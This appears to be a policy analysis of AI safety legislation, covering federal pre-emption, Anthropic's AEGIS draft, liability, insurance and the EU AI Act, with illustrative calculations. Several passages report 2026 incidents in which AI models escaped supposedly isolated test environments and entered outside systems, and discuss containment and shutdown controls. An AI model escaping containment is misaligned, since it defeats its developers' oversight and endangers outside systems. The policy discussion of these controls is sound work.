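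In 2026, Illinois went further than California by requiring audits. In Utah, a bill on safety plans and incident reports by Republican Doug Fiefia cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to try again. He objected to a three-year override, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI", as quoted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

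Under floor pre-emption, shown in the last row of the table, federal law sets a minimum and cancels only weaker state laws. Trahan proposed this on 19 November in a summary of her rewritten FRONTIER Act, which would also widen incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

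A floor removes most of the danger of a bad exchange. But someone still has to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one, which is difficult if, for example, the state law has a shorter reporting deadline but covers fewer incidents. A court that compared the laws as a whole might throw out the shorter deadline along with the narrower coverage. Comparing them duty by duty would avoid this, though companies would then have to follow a mixture of state and federal rules.

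The technology industry wants Congress to end that mixture. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that inconsistent laws are especially expensive for small companies and could make some services leave a state. His association estimates that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would bring in more tax. That estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and does not measure effects on safety. But the cost of inconsistent laws affects what Congress can pass, because some members will not vote for an AI law that leaves state rules in place.

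The next Congress may override fewer state AI laws in exchange for federal requirements, because Democrats, who have largely resisted overriding those laws, won both houses in November. Unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so FRONTIER's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

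AEGIS would require the largest frontier developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, maintain a security programme and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each company regularly. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours.

The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could halt it. Officials could act before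 the harm occurred, but they would have to persuade the judge that a disaster on that scale was near.

Mowshowitz wrote after the leak that it was "not obvious this makes us safer than doing nothing", even if doing nothing meant no regulation at any level. He had not yet read the whole bill and was relying partly on other people's readings. He objected above all that the bill would cancel the most important state safety laws and give the public some transparency but little enforcement in return, although FRONTIER already offered more.

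If AEGIS is compared with no regulation at any level, the loss of state safety laws can't count against it, because there would be none to lose. His strongest claim therefore depends on the powers that courts and federal agencies have under general law. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI safety laws, makes this argument in more detail by comparing the draft with existing law. He thinks AEGIS would leave people less protected against catastrophe, partly because it appears to stop states from enforcing court orders that suspend a model. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for such an order, to stop further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. No court has granted it yet, so the value of the power that AEGIS might remove is uncertain.

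Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York legislature, finds parts of the draft weaker than existing state laws, including its reporting deadlines and the types of risk it covers. He also says the October draft falls short of Anthropic's own standard. In June, the company asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Its framework that month defined such a law as one at least as strong as the strongest measures it proposed.

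Bullock was more favourable, calling it a "pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and more than other leading AI companies had offered. He thought it improved on FRONTIER by employing auditors continuously and giving them better access to information. But it had almost no rulemaking power, a weaker power to stop models and no licensing of evaluators, which he regarded as the bare minimum. He also saw a case for limiting the government's power over models, since a president who disliked a company could abuse that power.

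Anthropic has reason to worry that an administration would misuse a power to stop models. The Trump administration banned it from Pentagon contracts in February, and in June Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Such a power could reduce safety if an administration used it to punish a company for refusing a dangerous request. The limits on this power also serve Anthropic's commercial interests, and Mowshowitz believes the company put those interests ahead of safety.

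Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, told critics that the draft was a basis for discussion and did not include everything the company wanted. He defended a single national standard for disclosure and incident reporting, and said the bill let states keep their liability law, whistleblower laws and rules to protect children. He said Anthropic would revise the text to make clear that states could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. On the power to stop models, he wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency but to apply a "meaningful standard".

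Cimino also pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model and would require companies to report a model that broke out of containment and entered outside systems. The reporting requirement would cover events like the Hugging Face attack, even if they didn't meet the $1 billion threshold for stopping a model. On this point, AEGIS is stronger than SB 53.

Mowshowitz welcomes the power over internal use but rejects the comparison with ordinary workplace dangers, because a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wants officials to stop the model first and argue in court afterwards, as FRONTIER would allow. He also notes that the government might depend on information from an evaluator the company had chosen.

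The two halves of the bill therefore depend on each other. Officials can stop a dangerous model only if they learn of the danger in time and can then halt the model, so the chance of stopping it is the chance that they learn in time multiplied by the chance that they can then act. The following figures are invented.

| | Officials learn in time | They then halt the model | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
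| Existing law | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| AEGIS with reliable evaluators | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| AEGIS with lenient evaluators | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Reliable evaluators and faster emergency orders | 80% | 70% | 56% |

In the second row, AEGIS makes models harder to stop but still improves safety because officials know much more. In the third, companies choose evaluators who miss half of what reliable ones would report, and the bill leaves people slightly less safe than existing law does. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the example suggests that licensing evaluators, which Bullock found missing from the draft, could determine whether the exchange is worthwhile. Cimino said that Anthropic was working on ways to stop companies from shopping around for lenient evaluators.

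### Safe harbours

AEGIS and FRONTIER leave victims' rights to sue developers largely unchanged. A safe harbour gives up some of the protection those rights provide to encourage companies to accept a new safeguard. The version of California's SB 813 that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have let private bodies certify AI models. A certified model's developer could then have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

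Suppose the fear of lawsuits makes developers careful enough to prevent $30 million of harm a year, and certification would prevent another $20 million. If a certificate blocked every lawsuit and all developers got one, the state would prevent $20 million of harm through certification but lose the $30 million of protection from lawsuits. If the certificate only made lawsuits harder to win and halved their deterrent effect, the state would still gain $20 million of protection but lose only $15 million.

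The same certification scheme can raise or lower safety depending on how much weight a certificate carries in court. If the final law made certification a complete defence, certifiers would have to be very good to make up for the lost liability. Without that defence, the scheme gives up no liability, though fewer companies might volunteer for it. As a middle course, the law could treat a certificate as evidence that the developer took care, but still let a victim win by proving a specific failure.

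FRONTIER gives some protection to evaluators instead of developers. In a lawsuit alleging wilful misconduct by an evaluator, the victim could not demand documents before the evaluator had a chance to get the case dismissed. This may encourage more organizations to evaluate models, but it also makes it harder to discover that an evaluator knowingly approved a dangerous one.

### Whether weak laws lead to strong ones

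Even a poor exchange might be worth accepting if it made a better law more likely later, but it would be harder to justify if politicians then considered the problem solved. California's experience partly fits both possibilities.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required large developers to have safety plans, outside audits and a way to shut down their models. He then convened the expert panel whose advice helped shape SB 53, a more modest bill. *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had opposed SB 1047, praised the new bill. Legislators dropped its requirement for outside audits before passing it.

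Audit requirements returned in Illinois in 2026, and then in the federal bills. Bullock says the state laws were always meant as a foundation for later ones, and that the Great American AI Act copied some of SB 53's transparency rules almost word for word.

But later bills also copied SB 53's weaknesses. When critics complained about the thresholds in AEGIS, Cimino replied that they came directly from California law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that all the American bills it compared define catastrophic risk by high casualties or large amounts of damage, while the European Union also counts damage to infrastructure, rights and the environment. SB 53 may have made the high threshold seem normal, although the earlier SB 1047 used a similar damage standard.

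New York offers the clearest sign that one state's law can weaken a stronger bill in another. The RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the top fine to $3 million. Without California's example, Hochul might have signed a stronger bill or vetoed the bill altogether.

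Companies can likewise cite an existing law as an alternative to a new one. In 2026, OpenAI objected to the AI rules in a Massachusetts bill and suggested that legislators consider a requirement like the one in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic supported the Massachusetts version. This example doesn't show that the Illinois law made the Massachusetts rules less likely to pass.

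A state can also weaken its own law. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with one based mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original law, so this is a case of a strong law provoking resistance rather than a weak one satisfying the demand for regulation.

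These cases can't establish cause, because too much else changed. Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April 2026, the Hugging Face attack followed in July, and voters changed control of Congress in November. Any of these could have produced stronger bills even if SB 53 had never passed. California also started with a demanding bill that failed, which might equally have helped by making a modest one look reasonable.

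Psychologists have tested a version of the question in experiments on the "foot-in-the-door" technique, which starts with a small request in the hope that people who agree will later accept a larger one. In the original 1966 study, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about safe driving in their front gardens. About 17% agreed when this was the first request, compared with 76% when an experimenter had earlier asked them to display a small sign on the same subject.

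*Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman et al., 1983) combined the later experiments and found that the effect was real on average but small, and that nearly half the studies found no effect or the opposite one. Because experimenters decided at random who received the small request, such studies can show that it changed how people responded to the larger one, but not that a legislature would respond in the same way. Unlike a householder, who decides alone and wants to act consistently, a legislature has many members, changes at elections and faces organized opposition.

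*Winners Take All* (Hellman, 1998) describes how partial reform can block further reform, using the example of formerly communist countries moving towards market economies. Hellman argued that the people who gained early from reform were often a greater obstacle to it than the people it hurt at first, such as workers who lost their jobs. Many economists had expected opposition from the second group. Where governments had freed only some prices, factory managers could buy materials cheaply at official prices and sell them abroad at market prices. Completing the reforms would have ended these profits, so the managers had a reason to resist and the money to do it.

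Hellman found that countries with more political competition, such as those with coalition governments and frequent changes of leader, tended to reform further. This fits his explanation, but he compared a small number of countries that also differed in wealth, history and ties to western Europe. Successful reform might also have made it easier for a country to keep its politics competitive. His study makes the mechanism credible but does not show how often it operates elsewhere.

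For AI, the argument applies best to laws that create a group that later reform would hurt. Evaluators who earned fees under a lenient system would have a reason to oppose licensing, and developers who had won an override of state laws would have a reason to defend that override. A duty to publish safety frameworks gives few people a reason to resist change, so it is less likely to obstruct later reform than a law that requires audits in exchange for cancelling stronger state rules.

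## When a package is better than a partial rule

A legislator voting on an evaluation bill needs to know whether leaving out other safeguards makes the bill harmful or only less useful. If the bill would be harmful, she should hold out for the missing safeguards. If it would only be less useful, her choice depends on how soon a full package would arrive and whether passing the bill now would delay the package.

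### A test for complements

She can start by estimating the expected harm under each combination of two measures, evaluations and containment. These figures are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

| | No containment rule | Containment rule |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluation rule | 100 | 90 |
| Evaluation rule | 105 | 60 |

Containment lowers harm by 10 without an evaluation rule, because some companies test their models anyway, and by 45 with one. The evaluation rule raises harm by 5 without containment and lowers it by 30 with containment. The two measures are complements because each does more good when the other is present.

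A quick check is to add the figures for each measure alone and compare that sum with the sum of the figures for neither and both. Here the first sum is 105 + 90 = 195 and the second is 100 + 60 = 160. The difference of 35 is the extra benefit of combining the measures. If the first sum were smaller than the second, the measures would be substitutes.

Complements can still be worth adopting one at a time. If evaluations alone reduced harm to 95, the two measures would still be complements, but either alone would be an improvement. A measure is unsafe to adopt alone only if it leaves harm higher than having no rule would, as evaluations do in the original example.

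The order of adoption therefore matters. If parliament starts with containment, harm falls from 100 to 90, and then to 60 when evaluations follow. If it starts with evaluations, harm rises to 105 until it adopts containment. With a three-year gap between the two laws, starting with evaluations causes $45 million more harm in total, and the second law might never pass.

This method soon becomes too complicated for larger packages, since five measures have 32 possible combinations. A legislator can instead ask whether each measure makes anyone do something hazardous, such as running a model without its filters, giving outsiders a copy of its weights or relying on a certificate. If so, the safeguard against that hazard should take effect before the measure or on the same day. Whistleblower protection creates no such hazard, so it can pass alone.

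The table also assumes that nobody contains tests properly without a rule. Suppose companies responsible for a share v of the harm already do. Evaluations reduce harm by 30 for those companies and raise it by 5 for the rest, so an evaluation rule breaks even when 30v = 5(1 − v), or v = 1/7. In this example, the rule helps if companies responsible for more than about 14% of the harm already have good containment. But the legislator should count only containment that works. In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both believed their test environments were isolated.

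### How long to wait

Containment alone is better than no rule, but a legislator might still vote against it if she expected it to delay a full package. Suppose the package would otherwise arrive in T years, and passing the partial rule would delay it by D years. For the first T years, the country has the partial rule instead of no rule, which reduces harm. For the next D years, it has the partial rule instead of the package, which increases harm. The partial rule is worth passing if the reduction is larger:

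T × (harm with no rule − harm with the partial rule) > D × (harm with the partial rule − harm with the package)

Rearranging this gives the longest acceptable delay:

D < T × (harm with no rule − harm with the partial rule) ÷ (harm with the partial rule − harm with the package)

Suppose annual harm is 100 with no rule, 90 with the partial rule and 50 with the package. If the package is two years away, the partial rule is worth passing as long as it delays the package by less than half a year. If the package is ten years away, the limit is two and a half years.

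| Harm with the partial rule | Longest acceptable delay, package due in 2 years | Longest acceptable delay, package due in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 15 days | 2½ months |
| 90 | 6 months | 2½ years |
| 75 | 2 years | 10 years |
| 60 | 8 years | 40 years |

Two people who are equally worried about AI can therefore disagree about a partial rule because they expect it to prevent different amounts of harm. When the package is two years away, someone who thinks a reporting law would prevent 1% of the harm should oppose the law if it would delay the package by even a month. Someone who thinks it would prevent 25% should accept a delay of almost two years.

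Nobody knows T, so the legislator has to estimate it. If the size of the delay doesn't depend on T, she should use the average wait rather than the most likely one. Suppose the package has an 80% chance of passing in one year and a 20% chance of taking eleven. If the partial rule reduces harm to 90, the most likely wait of one year would allow a delay of three months, while the average wait of three years would allow nine. Advocates who expect to win quickly may underestimate the value of a partial rule because they overlook the chance of a long wait.

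The package may also never pass. Suppose it has a 50% chance of passing in two years and otherwise won't pass within ten. Expected harm over those ten years is 800 without the partial rule and 900 − 320p with it, where p is the new chance that the package passes after two years. So the partial rule is worth passing unless it reduces the package's chance from 50% to below about 31%.

A partial rule might also get the package passed sooner, for example by creating an office with trained staff or by showing how often incidents happen. If so, a rule that reduces harm by itself involves no tradeoff. A rule that increases harm by itself could also be worthwhile, but only if it speeds up the package enough to offset that harm. With the figures for evaluations and containment, requiring evaluations alone would have to bring forward a package due in two years by almost three months.

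The calculation leaves out the possibility that a partial rule weakens the package. Suppose the partial rule lowers annual harm from 100 to 90 for two years without delaying the package, but legislators then settle for a package that leaves annual harm at 60 instead of 50. The partial rule prevents 20 units of harm before the package arrives, but the weaker package then allows 10 more units each year, which cancels the benefit by the end of the fourth year. New York's weakening of the RAISE Act suggests that this danger is real.

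It also assumes that the danger stays constant. If AI becomes more dangerous each year, a delay does more harm because it comes at the end, when the danger is greatest. Suppose all the harm figures double every year. The partial rule reduces harm by 10 in the first year and 20 in the second, but each year of delay after that adds 160. The longest acceptable delay falls from six months to about ten weeks. But if a catastrophe is likely before the package could arrive, only the partial rule can help, and only if it reduces the risk of that particular catastrophe.

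### Liability alongside safety standards

Economists have studied liability more closely than any other safeguard that might accompany a safety standard. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) explains why neither liability nor regulation works perfectly alone. A regulator doesn't know how much harm each company could do, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. Companies know their own risks better, but liability doesn't make them careful enough if victims might not sue or the companies could not pay for all the damage.

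In Shavell's numerical example, an accident would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of damage, depending on who caused it. Someone who spends x dollars on care has an e^(−x/10) chance of causing an accident. If the regulator uses only a standard, the best standard requires everyone to spend $86.12 on care.

| Most that a party can pay | Chance that victims sue | Better tool if used alone | Best standard when combined with liability |
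|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Standard | $86.12 |

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) calls using liability and regulation together "generally socially advantageous". When victims usually sue and companies can usually pay, the regulator can lower its standard because liability leads most parties to spend more on safety than the standard requires. But when only half of victims sue and nobody can pay more than $60,000, liability adds nothing to the standard.

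The "best" policy in this model has the lowest total of expected harm and spending on care, so it may not be the safest. By Shavell's formulas, the $86.12 standard alone leaves an average expected harm of $10 per party. Keeping that standard and adding liability, with assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of a lawsuit, reduces expected harm to about $8.80. But if the regulator also lowers the standard to $70, expected harm rises to about $11.40. That combination is more efficient than the $86.12 standard alone but less safe. A legislature that cares mainly about safety should add liability without lowering the standard.

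In a 1987 version of their article, Kolstad and colleagues studied companies that don't know how much care a court will demand. A company that is very unsure may take too little care, because even a large effort might not satisfy the court. A company that is only slightly unsure may take more care than is efficient, because a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of losing. A safety standard makes companies more careful in both cases, so it corrects the first problem but worsens the second, which wastes money but does not increase accidents. AI probably resembles the first case, since courts have rarely ruled on how careful a developer must be. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a new technology with this problem.

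Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, argued that these models don't make a strong case for using both tools. In the model by Kolstad and colleagues, a regulator could achieve the best outcome with a standard alone. In Shavell's, courts could make up for victims who don't sue by increasing damages. If only half of victims sue, each successful victim would receive twice her loss. Schmitz showed that when courts do this and all companies are equally wealthy, using both tools is never better than using the right one alone.

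Combining a safety standard with liability can still help if some companies are much richer than others. The standard makes poor companies take a minimum of care, while the threat of damages makes rich ones do more. This fits AI well, because developers range from small start-ups to some of the world's most valuable companies.

The choice between the tools also depends on the type of harm. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations:

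- who knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for the harm
- whether victims would sue
- what each system costs to run.

AI developers usually know more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability over standards. But a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns, and the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used. Both problems favour standards. Liability is therefore likely to do more than standards against everyday harm, but less against catastrophes.

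Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants liability to be central to AI policy, accepts this limit. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the company, so it would have no financial reason to prevent an even higher death toll. He proposes that a company pay punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's actual loss, when a smaller accident reveals that it ran such a risk. Weil also writes for the Institute for Law & AI that liability alone cannot solve the shortage of safety research, because rivals share the benefits of any discovery.

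Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) applied economic theory to AI in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* and found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough to produce the best outcome. When testing was cheap, requiring tests and making developers liable for harm to outsiders came close to the best outcome. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* describes this liability as limited, so the recommended package would cap what developers pay.

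A later version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), recommends a different combination. A regulator would first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a trial in a restricted setting, known as a sandbox. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. Tests have consequences in both versions, but in the newer one they come from a regulator's decision rather than a lawsuit. Both results are theoretical and don't show how well real courts or regulators would do the job.

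### What insurance can add

Liability insurance could help cover damage that companies can't pay for, and insurers might charge careful developers lower premiums. But Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that compulsory insurance would probably not work without liability.

Suppose an AI model causes an average of $10 million of harm a year, and its developer could spend $1 million to reduce that by $4 million. If victims can recover all their losses, the developer's insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and making the model safer could reduce the premium by about $4 million. If gaps in the law let victims recover only a tenth of their losses, the same improvement would reduce the premium by only $400,000. The developer would then save money by leaving the model as it was, even though it had bought all the insurance the law required.

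Weil and Arnold also think transparency alone is not enough. They compare AI with climate change, where decades of evidence about fossil fuels did not give companies enough reason to cut emissions. They think making AI developers pay for harm would work much like a carbon price.

Yet even with liability, insurers may do little for safety. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point to cyber insurance, which American officials once hoped would spread good security practices. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that couldn't show whether a company had set up its defences properly. They based most premiums on revenue and industry, so better security rarely made insurance cheaper. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 caught them by surprise. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder to assess, and conclude that only rules that apply before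 harm occurs are likely to change companies' behaviour much. They don't think regulation will be easy either, but want reporting, audits and tests to start early.

Trout (2026), who works for a company that insures AI, is more hopeful in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He argues that even crude premiums can slow a dangerous race if they rise with the scale of a company's activity. He also argues that insurers can estimate the risk of rare disasters fairly well when they know they are covering them. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which he says was close to the truth, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000. But he agrees that insurance needs transparency rules and clear liability, because otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to pay for lawyers than to prevent accidents.

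Few insurers are ready to cover large AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. OpenAI could reportedly get only about $300 million of coverage, far less than a catastrophe could cost. A law that required full coverage immediately might therefore effectively ban some developers.

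CSIS proposes starting with a federal database of AI incidents, because its other recommendations depend on the data. Those recommendations include licensed bodies to verify companies' safety measures and, later, government support for catastrophic losses. Insurers can't set useful premiums without information about losses, but the database would have some value even if insurers never used it.

### The European Union's package

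The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice are the closest to a package now in force. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires developers to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Developers may meet these duties without signing the Code.

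The duties for these models began on the same day in August 2025, so Europe had no period when evaluations were compulsory but security was not. The Commission's power to fine developers started a year later, so for the first year companies faced a broad set of duties with weaker enforcement. Weaker enforcement is a different gap from the one left by a law that omits a safeguard.

The package may still be incomplete for cases like the 2026 incidents, in which outsiders needed protection from a model. The Act's cybersecurity duty concerns protecting the model from attackers. The duty to reduce serious risks could cover such cases, but the Act does not set out what a safe test environment requires. A regulator could address this gap without a new law by explaining how that duty applies to tests.

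Liability is the clearest missing part. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to sue. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The directive would have complemented the AI Act, because a breach of the Act could have helped a victim win and the records the Act requires could have become evidence.

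The Commission later withdrew the proposal, and according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, the European Parliament decided not to challenge the withdrawal. Europeans can still sue under national law. A revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It makes some evidence easier to obtain, but it is limited to defective products and losses such as injury or damaged property, so it would not help someone who lost a job offer because an AI system discriminated against her.

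There is no evidence that withdrawing the directive made the AI Act harmful. The Act still requires companies to evaluate and protect their models, and victims kept the legal rights they already had. The withdrawal probably made the package less effective, since companies that break the rules have less to fear from lawsuits. In Shavell's model, weaker liability is a reason to set higher safety standards.

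The Act also shows how long a package can take. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than four years before the duties on general-purpose models began. If harms had been 100 with no rule, 90 with a partial rule and 50 with the package, a partial rule would have been worth adopting during that wait if it delayed the package by no more than about a year. But the wait had some benefit, because the original proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models and legislators added them during the negotiations. A faster law might have missed the models that now cause the most concern.

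### The drawbacks of a package

A legislator who holds out for a package may wait years and still end up with a partial law. Suppose a bill contains five measures, each with an 80% chance of surviving the negotiations. If the chances are independent, all five survive only about a third of the time. She should therefore check what would happen if negotiators dropped any one of the measures. If evaluations are unsafe without containment, the bill could make the evaluation duty start only once a containment standard is in force.

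A package also costs more to run. Companies have to follow safety rules even if they would never have caused an accident, whereas, as Shavell points out, courts deal with liability only after harm has happened. If a company has $10 million to spend on safety and a package requires it to spend $3 million on two useless reports, the company may take that money from work that would have prevented accidents. A package can therefore also reduce overall safety if its bad parts displace more protection than its good parts add.

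The more measures a legislature adopts at once, the more likely it is to make a mistake. If each of five measures has a 10% chance of being harmful, and the chances are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one is harmful. Weil and Arnold warn that it is hard to choose specific precautions in a young field where people still disagree about what works. Once companies have hired staff and built their procedures around a rule, removing it may be difficult even if it was a mistake.

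It may also be hard to find the mistake. If five duties start on the same day and harm falls, researchers can't easily tell which of them helped. Denmark's aviation law raised the same problem. American states adopted their data-breach laws at different times, which made the effects much easier to study.

A package should usually be small. It should include containment alongside evaluations, but not a duty to label synthetic video, because waiting for agreement on that would only delay the rest. Legislators can also set a date for reviewing the law and let a regulator update technical details, although a weak regulator could use that flexibility to relax the rules.

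### What should accompany each duty

The least a law needs depends on the duty, and the evidence is thinner for some duties than for others.

Shutdown duties have had less practical testing than evaluations, audits or incident reporting. An attacker who gained control of the shutdown mechanism could turn off software that hospitals or power companies rely on. The developer also can't switch off a stolen copy running elsewhere, so a shutdown duty is fully effective only if the model's weights are secure. It can still be useful without secure weights, because it works on the copies the developer controls.

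The measures below are a minimum for avoiding the harms described, not everything that would make each duty work well.

| Duty | Least that should accompany it | What this helps to prevent | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Containment checked before each test and live monitoring; protection of model weights; power to act on a bad result | Escapes, theft and false assurance | Escapes observed in 2026; theft caused by testing and false assurance argued |
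| Audits | Licensed auditors with full access; limits on replacing a strict auditor; a duty to report serious findings; no immunity from lawsuits for passing | Lenient auditors, hidden dangers and misplaced trust | Weak certification observed with website seals; argued for AI |
| Incident reporting | Limits on using the report itself in court; protection for staff and contractors who speak up; experts who can warn other companies | Silence, fewer internal investigations and repeated accidents | More reporting under legal protection observed in aviation; fewer investigations argued for AI |
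| Shutdown duties | Regular practice; strict control over who can use the mechanism; prompt warnings; clear conditions for an order and quick court review; backup plans for essential services | Late or abusive orders, sabotage and sudden loss of vital services | Mostly argued |
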